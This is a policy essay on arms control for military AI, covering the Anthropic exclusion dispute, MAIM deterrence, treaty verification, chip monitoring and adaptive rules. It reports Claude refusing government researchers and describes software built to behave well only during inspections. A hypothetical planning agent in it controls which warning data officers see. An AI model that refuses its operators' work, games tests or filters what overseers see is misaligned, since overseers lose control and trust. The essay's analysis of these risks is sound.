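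The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes, however, that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery.

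In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. The exclusion remains in force for now.

Johansen and Kruck's theory helps to explain the government's response, since rivalry with China and fast progress in AI both pushed it towards hard control. In this case, however, the government used that control to remove a limit on military use. A company's refusal can delay deployment and force a public argument, but it stops deployment only if the government cannot buy a similar product elsewhere.

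An American company's refusal to support its government's military use of AI does little to reassure a foreign rival, which cannot know how long the refusal will last. Chinese companies have much less freedom to refuse their government, so American officials can object that limits set by American companies would restrain only the United States. That objection would be much weaker if both governments accepted the same limit and imposed it on their suppliers.

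### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States could also try to enforce restraint through threats. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this approach with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their concern was superintelligence, or AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. If only one state had it, that state might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate its rivals and even escape nuclear deterrence.

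Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. A rival might first secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly attack the project's computers, and finally bomb its data centres. If every major power knew its project would meet this response, none would have much reason to start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of attacking first.

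In the restraint game, the threat of sabotage makes deploying alone less attractive. Suppose successful sabotage cuts the lone deployer's payoff from 4 to 1. If sabotage has more than a one-in-three chance of success, deploying alone has a lower expected payoff than the 3 from mutual restraint. A rival with a 60% chance of detecting the project and a 60% chance of stopping a project it detects has an overall chance of 36%, which is just enough. The required chance rises with the stakes. If superintelligence were worth 10, it would have to exceed 78%, so both detection and sabotage would have to be more reliable.

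In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much the company had achieved with limited resources. Development spread over several laboratories is even harder to follow, and a rival's spies could steal technology as well as monitor it.

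Arnold warns that it could be disastrous for a state to miss a real breakthrough, or to attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for a civilian computing network. If each government feared that the other was about to attack, each would have a reason to attack first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and here it would centre on data centres rather than missile silos.

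Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross. MIRI, a research institute that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line would come too late, because an AI system might already be improving very quickly by then. A state could also automate its research a little at a time, so that no single step justified an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten a response to a particular violation.

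MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. It cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges but probably reached only about 11% of those it could have hit. With so much at stake, a state might continue despite the delay, and its rival would then have to threaten broader attacks, including on targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became well protected against covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only missile threats would remain.

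Past sabotage offers limited reassurance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. Neither Iran nor Germany had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them. An attack on a data centre in either country could therefore start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

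Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments will spy on rival projects and consider sabotage whether or not anyone endorses MAIM, so it is better for them to discuss their red lines and plan a gradual response. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no state seems eager to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

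This is a good argument for discussing red lines, but weaker evidence that the threats would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may decide to risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and answer that protecting the project would still use up resources and slow it down. If so, the threat might delay the project without producing a stable agreement.

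Some of MAIM's critics would rather make sabotage less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making a country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. A government that trusted its industry to recover would feel less pressure to strike first, much as hidden submarines reduce the pressure on a nuclear power. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a serious escalation. The two approaches conflict, and the choice between them depends on whether a state has more to fear from sabotage or from a rival that nobody can stop.

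### When rivals have had reason to agree

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 met most of the conditions that the game suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against long-range missiles to two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Neither knew how to stop a full-scale attack, and adding warheads was cheaper than adding interceptors, so a state that built more defences alone would have gained little. The two were also roughly equal in nuclear strength, so a limit did not leave either permanently behind.

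Detection was also quick. A national missile defence needed huge radars that took years to build in plain view of satellites. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The United States had therefore discovered the breach before the Soviet Union could benefit from it. It protested but kept the treaty, which was wiser than following the game's rule of ending cooperation for good after one breach. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, which never entered service.

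The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. By then Russia was much weaker, and Washington wanted defences against smaller states such as North Korea. The United States expected to gain more from deploying defences alone and was less afraid of a costly arms race, so it no longer had enough reason to stay in the treaty.

Rivals can change some of these conditions. They can start with a limit that would do them little harm if the other side cheats, and add to it after several years of compliance. They can also make violations easier to detect. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to carry verifiable markings or use distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to large markets. A state could still hide an unmarked system, but rivals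 would at least have markings or hardware to check, rather than only software that is identical to a civilian product.

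## What a rule can limit and how compliance could be checked

A rule on military AI can restrict the machine, its software, the computer chips used to train that software, the decision to use the machine or the place where it operates. Which of these it restricts largely determines how easily a rival can detect a breach. For example, inspectors can count the drones in a hangar but cannot see how each one selects a target.

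### Five kinds of limit

| What the rule restricts | Example | What an inspector could observe | What the inspector could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical platforms | At most 500 armed drones of a certain size | Airframes, serial numbers and factories | Hidden drones, or civilian ones that an army arms later |
| A software function | No drone may select its own targets | Behaviour in a test, or the software if its owner allows access | A different version that the owner installs later |
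| A use or decision | An officer must approve each strike | Records, staffing and training | False records and hurried approvals |
| A place or target | No armed drones within 100 km of a nuclear missile base | The position of drones, from radar or satellites | Small drones that fly low |
| Inputs | No training run above a certain size | Chip sales, large data centres and electricity use | Small sites, and models that someone else trained |

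Limits on place need the least cooperation, because a state can watch the area around its own bases. However, it may discover a breach only minutes before an attack. Limits on inputs can take effect years earlier, but they also affect civilian work that uses the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) describes this as a general dilemma of arms control, since states want to curb costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses.

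Negotiators can also support a rule that is hard to check with one that is easier to check. For example, they could require every armed drone to carry a radio through which an operator can stop it. A radio would not prove that anyone was using it, but its absence would be clear evidence of a breach, much as the lack of one made Ukrainian specialists suspicious of Russia's V2U drone.

### Two drones that differ only in software

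Suppose drones A and B have the same airframe, camera, processor and explosive charge. Drone A attacks only a vehicle that its pilot has selected, while drone B searches an area and selects a vehicle itself. An inspector who took both apart would find identical parts. The difference could be a single setting that makes drone A wait for approval.

The owner could let inspectors examine an approved version of the software and record its hash, a short string of characters computed from a file that changes if the file is altered even slightly. Inspectors could then pick drones at random and check that they carried the approved version. But once the inspectors left, the owner could replace a drone's software in minutes, whereas building a battleship in breach of a treaty took years.

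A chip that runs only software signed with an agreed digital key would make this harder. But a rival that held part of the key could block an urgent repair during a war, so few armed forces would accept the arrangement.

Comparing program code is not enough to check compliance. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) points out that two AI systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently because of how their developers trained them. Training sets billions of numerical parameters, which nobody can read as a list of rules.

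No instrument can yet show what an AI system will do in the way that neutron measurements once showed inspectors which type of missile they were examining. The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. This worked because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

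### Why arms control is rare

A state could in principle prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating (which they call the transparency requirement) but not so much that the rival would do better by attacking or building up its own forces (the security requirement).

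In their model, monitoring is good enough to deter cheating if:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance and withdraw after a breach. G is the advantage of having the new weapon over being caught without it, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is again the discount factor. The cheat also loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because in the model a finished weapon becomes known at once.

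With invented values of 10% for λ, 0.95 for δ, 1 for S, 8 for G and 0.1 for k, the left side is 0.095 + 0.855τ and the right side is 0.66, so monitoring must detect at least 66% of attempts. If any inspections able to detect more than 50% would also show the rival how to win a war, no level of monitoring would meet both requirements, and the two states could not reach an agreement. If better procedures raised the safe maximum to 80%, any level between 66% and 80% would work.

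If inspections reveal no militarily useful information, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the states can add inspections until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War shows what can happen when the trade-off is severe. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

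Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspections might have helped with aircraft, but Britain opposed them partly because they would have revealed how low its military supplies were.

In the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive factories. The final treaty provided for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

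Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose these cases for their variety, and other causes also contributed, so the figure is an upper estimate of how much spending the trade-off explains in these cases.

AI targeting software has almost every feature that makes it hard to check compliance without exposing military secrets. It is small and quick to change, it resembles civilian software, and armies keep it on computers that hold other secrets. To learn whether a drone attacks only tanks, inspectors might ask for its training images, its confidence thresholds and a copy of the model. A rival with this material could work out which camouflage hides targets from the drone and which decoys it would attack. Observing the drone's flights from a distance would be much safer for its owner but would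 reveal little about how it chooses targets.

An independent body could examine the model and report only whether it complied. Coe and Vaynman see promise in such third parties if both sides trust them to report violations and keep spies out. The weapons inspections in Iraq show how hard it is to keep spies out.

### New START: counting visible objects

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to 2026, shows how much inspectors can do when a rule applies to large objects. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), it allowed each country:

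- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, including those not deployed.

Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the number and location of their weapons. The U.S. State Department lists 43 further types of notification, for events such as missile tests and the movement of weapons. For instance, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the United States told Russia whenever one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours.

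Each country could also make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors arrived at short notice, chose one missile and counted its warheads, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) describes. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were built.

Random checks made it risky to cheat on a large scale. Suppose one missile in ten secretly carried extra warheads. A single check would have a 10% chance of finding such a missile, but ten checks would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). Satellites gave each country another way to verify the other's data.

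Under the New START nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia each used all 18 of their permitted inspections in the first year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States responded that June by withholding most notifications and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. It still notified Russia of missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement required.

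New START expired in February 2026. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it received no reply. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Russia also wants British and French weapons taken into account.

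The meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen in November produced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos from space, but they no longer have the inspections that showed how many warheads a missile carried.

States could declare, number and inspect large armed drones in much the same way. That would help enforce a limit on how many there are, but a rule on how they select targets would need other checks.

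### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons but allows work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. Whether the work is legal therefore often depends on its purpose, which an inspector may find as hard to establish as the purpose of AI software.

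Britain, which proposed the Biological Weapons Convention, doubted during the negotiations that verification was technically possible. The United States had less need for verification because it had already given up its biological weapons, which the Nixon administration considered militarily useless. The convention therefore has no inspections. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

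After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran part of its secret weapons programme through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident but could not prove it without access to the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, exposed the programme when he defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

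These revelations encouraged states to negotiate a verification protocol, and by 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that the checks would not catch a determined violator but would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it claimed the protocol failed both the transparency and security requirements. Supporters thought imperfect checks would still make cheating harder, but the talks collapsed and no protocol has followed.

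American policy had also changed. The same administration left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so its distrust of binding agreements may have mattered as much as the draft's technical weaknesses. Similarly, a government that does not want a limit on military AI might reject one even if inspection methods improved.

### Checking AI weapons and human decisions

Because software keeps changing, one inspection cannot establish that an AI weapon will go on complying. Thomas Reinhold, a German peace researcher, has proposed checks across a system's whole life cycle. For a drone, these could work as follows:

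1. During development, the owner declares what the drone is for and which targets it may attack.
2. Before deployment, inspectors watch tests and record the hash of the approved software.
3. In service, the owner announces major updates, and inspectors compare hashes on drones they pick at random.
4. After a disputed attack, investigators examine the drone's records.

An owner who installed different software after the tests would then risk discovery later. Each extra check would also give a rival another chance to learn the drone's weaknesses.

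Records are especially useful for rules on human decisions. Küsters and Conradie suggest that states restrict systems whose attacks nobody can later trace to human decisions. Negotiators would then not have to define autonomy, because investigators would only have to check whether a usable record existed.

A tamper-evident log could record what the software recommended, who approved it and when. Each entry would include the hash of the previous one, so if someone altered an old entry, its hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. An army could also give its latest hash to a neutral body every day, so that it could not later rewrite the whole log undetected. The hash would reveal nothing about the targets, and the army would show the entries only if a dispute arose.

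Timestamps in such a log could reveal hurried approvals. Küsters and Conradie cite a Guardian report that the goal for the American military's Maven targeting system was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour by 2024, with each officer making one every 72 seconds. At that rate an officer makes 50 decisions an hour, so the goal would require 20 officers working without a break. Küsters and Conradie propose a minimum review period before anyone can act on a recommendation, and a log would show whether officers waited.

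A log cannot prove that an officer thought about the decision during the wait. An army could enter false information from the start or omit some attacks, though investigators might notice an attack with no matching entry. Companies use tamper-evident logs for civilian purposes, but no rival armies are known to have used them to check each other's targeting.

Supervised demonstrations have a longer military record. Under New START, the United States held an exhibition to show Russia that its B-1B bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Those aircraft had been physically altered, and reversing the change would have taken time. But a software demonstration shows only how one version behaves under the test conditions. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits in laboratories for years because their software recognised the test and changed how the engine ran. A drone's software could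 similarly be designed to behave well only during inspections, though inspectors could reduce this risk by bringing their own targets and changing the scenario without warning.

Küsters and Conradie also want developers to publish standard test results for how their models respond to military crises. They admit that developers could stage such results, so a rival might not be able to tell a state that complied from one that did not. They see the measure as a way to build confidence under uncertainty.

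### Monitoring chips and training runs

Most of the recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking or enforcing such agreements, and divides the work into tracking new chips, finding existing ones that owners have hidden, and making sure nobody uses a monitored chip for a banned purpose.

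Tracking new chips looks feasible because TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

At a declared data centre, they could then use several methods to check what the chips were doing:

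- They could measure electricity use and the flow of data between chips, which differ between training a model and running one.
- They could ask the developer to save copies of a model during training, then rerun a randomly chosen stretch to see whether it produced the next copy.
- They could limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs but allow many ordinary uses.
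- If they remained unsure, they could have the chips switched off and confirm that they stayed off.

Researchers have tested parts of the rerunning method on small models. Using it between rivals would be much harder because inspectors would need a developer's data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that relies on these methods. An international technical body would check how owners used their chips, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use it could not adequately verify. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. No government has adopted the draft, and it covers far more than military AI because it aims to prevent superintelligence.

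Hidden chips are the weakest point of these proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them, but had located the data centres of only 15%. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one study, a program identified every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips may have the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study with public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. But a state that tried to hide its chips might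 conceal more than 10,000.

Whether this matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each of three proposed limits if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second.

| Chips at the hidden site | 10^24 calculations | 10^25 calculations | 10^27 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
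| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |

A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break the strictest limit within a month but would take impractically long to break the loosest. A loose limit is much easier to enforce but allows more powerful models. Better algorithms will let developers get the same results with fewer calculations, so a limit would have to fall over time to have the same effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may learn to combine many small sites for one large training run.

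Chip monitoring, like other chip controls, could help with the large models behind advanced cyber agents or command systems, but it would do little about autonomous drones or models that companies have already released.

### What states and researchers have demonstrated

| Check | What states or researchers have demonstrated | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and numbering weapons | American and Russian inspectors did this under New START | Whether it would work for millions of small drones |
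| Physical sensors | Inspectors used them to tell missiles apart under the INF Treaty | Any equivalent for AI software |
| Tamper-evident logs | Companies use them for civilian records | Use between rival armies, and proof that entries are true |
| Supervised demonstrations | The United States exhibited altered bombers | Assurance that software behaves the same way after the test |
| Finding data centres | Researchers can find large ones from satellite images and public records | Finding small or deliberately hidden ones |
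| Checking training runs | Researchers have tested some methods on small models | A complete system that rival governments trust |

These checks cannot yet verify a ban on autonomous targeting, though they could support rules on the number and location of large drones. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside law, commercial interests and sovereignty, any of which could stop inspections before technical limits do.

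### Responding to a suspected breach

Suppose a state recovers a rival's drone and finds software that appears to choose its own targets, in breach of an agreement. The rival may have cheated, or a technician may have installed the wrong version. Private consultation gives the rival a chance to explain and correct a mistake before either government takes a public position. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for this purpose.

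A state that accuses another of a breach may be reluctant to show its evidence. If the evidence came from a spy in a drone factory, revealing it could expose the spy and make the next breach harder to detect. Evidence from agreed inspections or shared logs avoids this problem because both states already know how the accuser obtained it.

If consultation fails, the accuser could demand a challenge inspection at short notice at a site it chooses. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997 and lets the host protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment. No member has requested one. A government may fear that finding nothing would embarrass it, or that its rival would respond with a demand of its own. AI adds another difficulty, because an operator can delete software long before inspectors arrive. Inspectors would therefore need hashes or logs that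 the owner had deposited earlier.

Sanctions are the next option, but they can be hard to organise against a powerful state. In 2022 Russia used the complaint procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention for the first time, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. In the Security Council, only Russia and China voted for the investigation Russia proposed, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. Any of those three opponents could have vetoed the proposal even if it had won enough votes, and Russia could likewise veto an investigation of itself.

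A state can also suspend some of its own obligations, as the United States did with New START in 2023. This puts pressure on the violator without ending the agreement. But withholding data leaves both sides knowing less about each other when trust is already low, so it would be safer to keep crisis channels open and continue launch notices.

Withdrawal is the last resort. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 and spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance before leaving in 2019. Leaving freed the United States to build the same kind of missile, but it also removed Russia's legal duty to give up its missiles.

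## How rules can change as the technology changes

A treaty can fail even if every party complies with it, because engineers may build something that its drafters never thought to limit. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold review conferences about every five years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. The American research organisation METR tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they would take skilled people. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

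If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would double 15 times between review conferences. A model that could complete one-hour tasks at one conference could complete tasks of 32,768 hours at the next, or about 16 years of full-time work. This is not a forecast, because the trend may slow and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. For 2019–25 as a whole, METR found a slower doubling time of about seven months. Most of its tasks involve software, and its best-known measure counts a task as one the model can complete if it succeeds half the time, a success rate that would be useless for nuclear warning.

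The table shows how much longer AI's tasks would become while states were changing a rule.

| Time needed to change the rule | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| 20 months | 32 times | 7 times |
| 5 years | 32,768 times | 380 times |

Numerical limits go out of date especially quickly. As Maas notes in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, American officials revised the definition of a "supercomputer" they used in export controls six times between 1991 and 2001. The threshold rose from 195 million to 85 billion operations a second. One government could make these changes by itself, but a treaty with the same threshold might have needed every party's agreement each time.

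### How innovation undermines a rule

In *Innovation-Proof Governance for Military AI* (2019), Maas worried that diplomats were concentrating on human control of autonomous weapons, and that other military uses of AI would bypass whatever they agreed. He distinguished two ways innovation can disrupt a rule. The first, direct disruption, occurs when a new capability does not fit any of the rule's categories. For example, the Incidents at Sea Agreement defined aircraft as "manned", so the Reaper drone did not fit its definition.

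A technology disrupts a rule indirectly when the rule's categories still work but the technology changes the risks or what states want. The SALT I limit on missile launchers still applied after both superpowers put several warheads on each missile, but each launcher had become far more dangerous. *International Law Does Not Compute* applies the same distinction to the history of inventions that have shaped or destroyed international law.

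Maas developed these ideas in his 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, many approaches to governing AI will be too static unless they adapt to changes in the technology's uses, in international law and in the politics of the institutions involved. In *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Rayón-Viña (2026) describes three possible results for the law: it may develop to fill a gap, AI may take over some of the work of legal procedures, or a regime may decay because its members cannot agree on how to change it.

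The book also separates AI into techniques, the capabilities they produce, the applications of those capabilities, and their effects on society. A rule can address any of these. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Maas doubts that bans on techniques would work, because techniques either have civilian uses or do not correspond neatly to particular harms. He prefers to focus on capabilities.

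### A planning agent that nobody foresaw

Suppose the United States, Russia and China agree on a rule about AI in nuclear warning. The rule allows software to sort data from warning sensors, but it requires officers to examine the original data before they report an attack, and it bars software from recommending a nuclear response. An annex lists the programs the rule covers, which recognise missile launches in satellite images or estimate where a missile will land.

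Two years later, one of the three installs a planning agent that does neither. The agent decides where to point the sensors, which data to retrieve and which officers to alert. It also drafts orders to disperse bombers in case officers confirm an attack. One night a satellite detects a flash. The agent turns the other sensors towards missile bases to look for more launches, which leaves none to check whether the flash was a fire. The officers examine the original data, as the rule requires, but the agent has chosen which data they see.

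This disruption is direct because the agent fits neither category in the annex, and indirect because the bombers can now disperse within minutes. A rival that sees them move may fear an attack and raise its own alert level sooner than before.

The three governments could have limited techniques, such as by banning neural networks from warning systems, but the next agent might use a different technique. They could have limited the capability to direct sensors, if they had foreseen it. They could also have limited effects, by prohibiting any software from reducing the evidence or time people have to judge a warning. A rule on effects would cover the agent from the first day, although the governments might disagree about whether the agent had reduced the evidence or time. Earlier treaties contain several procedures for dealing with developments that their drafters did not foresee.

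### A broad purpose with lists that states can update

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines chemical weapons to include all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as medicine or farming. The types and quantities must also fit those purposes. A chemist who invents a new poison for war therefore breaks the ban even though no list names it. The convention separately lists, in schedules, the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.

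The Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to amend because a single opposing vote defeats an amendment, but its schedules, which list the chemicals it controls, are easier to change. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the members' annual conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change binds every member 180 days after formal notice.

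Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added chemicals to its schedules of controlled chemicals in 2019. In March 2018, attackers had used Novichok, a type of nerve agent from a Soviet weapons programme, against the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018, and Russia later proposed its own. Members adopted both sets by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a similar nerve agent that was not on the schedules but was covered by the convention's broad definition of chemical weapons.

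A warning treaty could copy this structure, with a general duty to protect people's ability to judge a warning and a list of software functions that states must declare. The duty would apply to the planning agent immediately, and the parties could add "software that directs warning sensors" to the list within a year or two. But a test based on purpose works for chemical weapons because a poisoner intends harm. Nobody installs a planning agent to mislead officers, so the duty would have to be defined by the agent's effects, which its owner would be the first to judge. Violations would also be hard to prove, because no test comparable to identifying a nerve agent in a blood sample would show that a planning agent had hidden the decisive piece of evidence.

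### Majority decisions that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer. Its parties do not need a new treaty to tighten the limits on gases it already covers. They first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision takes effect six months after formal notice and binds even the parties that voted against it.

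At least every four years, panels of experts assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology to inform these decisions. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main gases, CFCs, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries moved their deadline up to 1996. The parties have never needed a vote to make such an adjustment. It helped that manufacturers were finding substitutes, which made each tightening cheaper than governments had feared.

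Adding new gases to the Montreal Protocol, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2009, governments first proposed limits on HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The parties adopted the limits in Kigali in 2016, and they took effect in 2019.

The three nuclear powers could easily use a similar procedure to change a number in their warning rule, such as the minimum time officers must spend on the original data. Bringing the planning agent under the rule would be more like adding a new gas. They could avoid a ten-year wait only if the rule allowed them to add new functions by the quicker route.

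Under majority voting, two of the three parties could also impose a limit on the third, and Washington would worry that Moscow and Beijing would vote together. The Montreal Protocol has less of this problem because nearly 200 states belong to it, and few of them expect to be in the minority every time. Requiring all three parties to agree would remove Washington's worry, but it would also let the agent's owner block any limit on the agent.

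### A promise to negotiate about future technology

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972, they knew that other technologies, such as lasers, might one day replace interceptor missiles and radars. They wrote in Agreed Statement D, attached to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, that if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared, specific limits on them would be "subject to discussion". The two countries would discuss such limits in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that met in private, and both had to agree to any new limit.

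They came to disagree about what the treaty allowed in the meantime. It banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on space-based lasers. In 1985 his administration adopted a new interpretation of the treaty by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. He argued that Agreed Statement D would have been unnecessary if the treaty's bans already covered future technology, so the bans must apply only to the technology of 1972. On this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space as long as it negotiated before deploying them.

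Most of the Americans who had negotiated the treaty disagreed. They replied that the statement covered only the few defences the treaty let each country keep at fixed sites on land, and prevented either country from deploying a new technology there without agreement. On their reading, everything based in space remained banned, whatever technology it used. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record of the Senate's 1972 debate and concluded in 1987 that senators had approved the treaty on this stricter reading. Congress refused to pay for tests that would breach this reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

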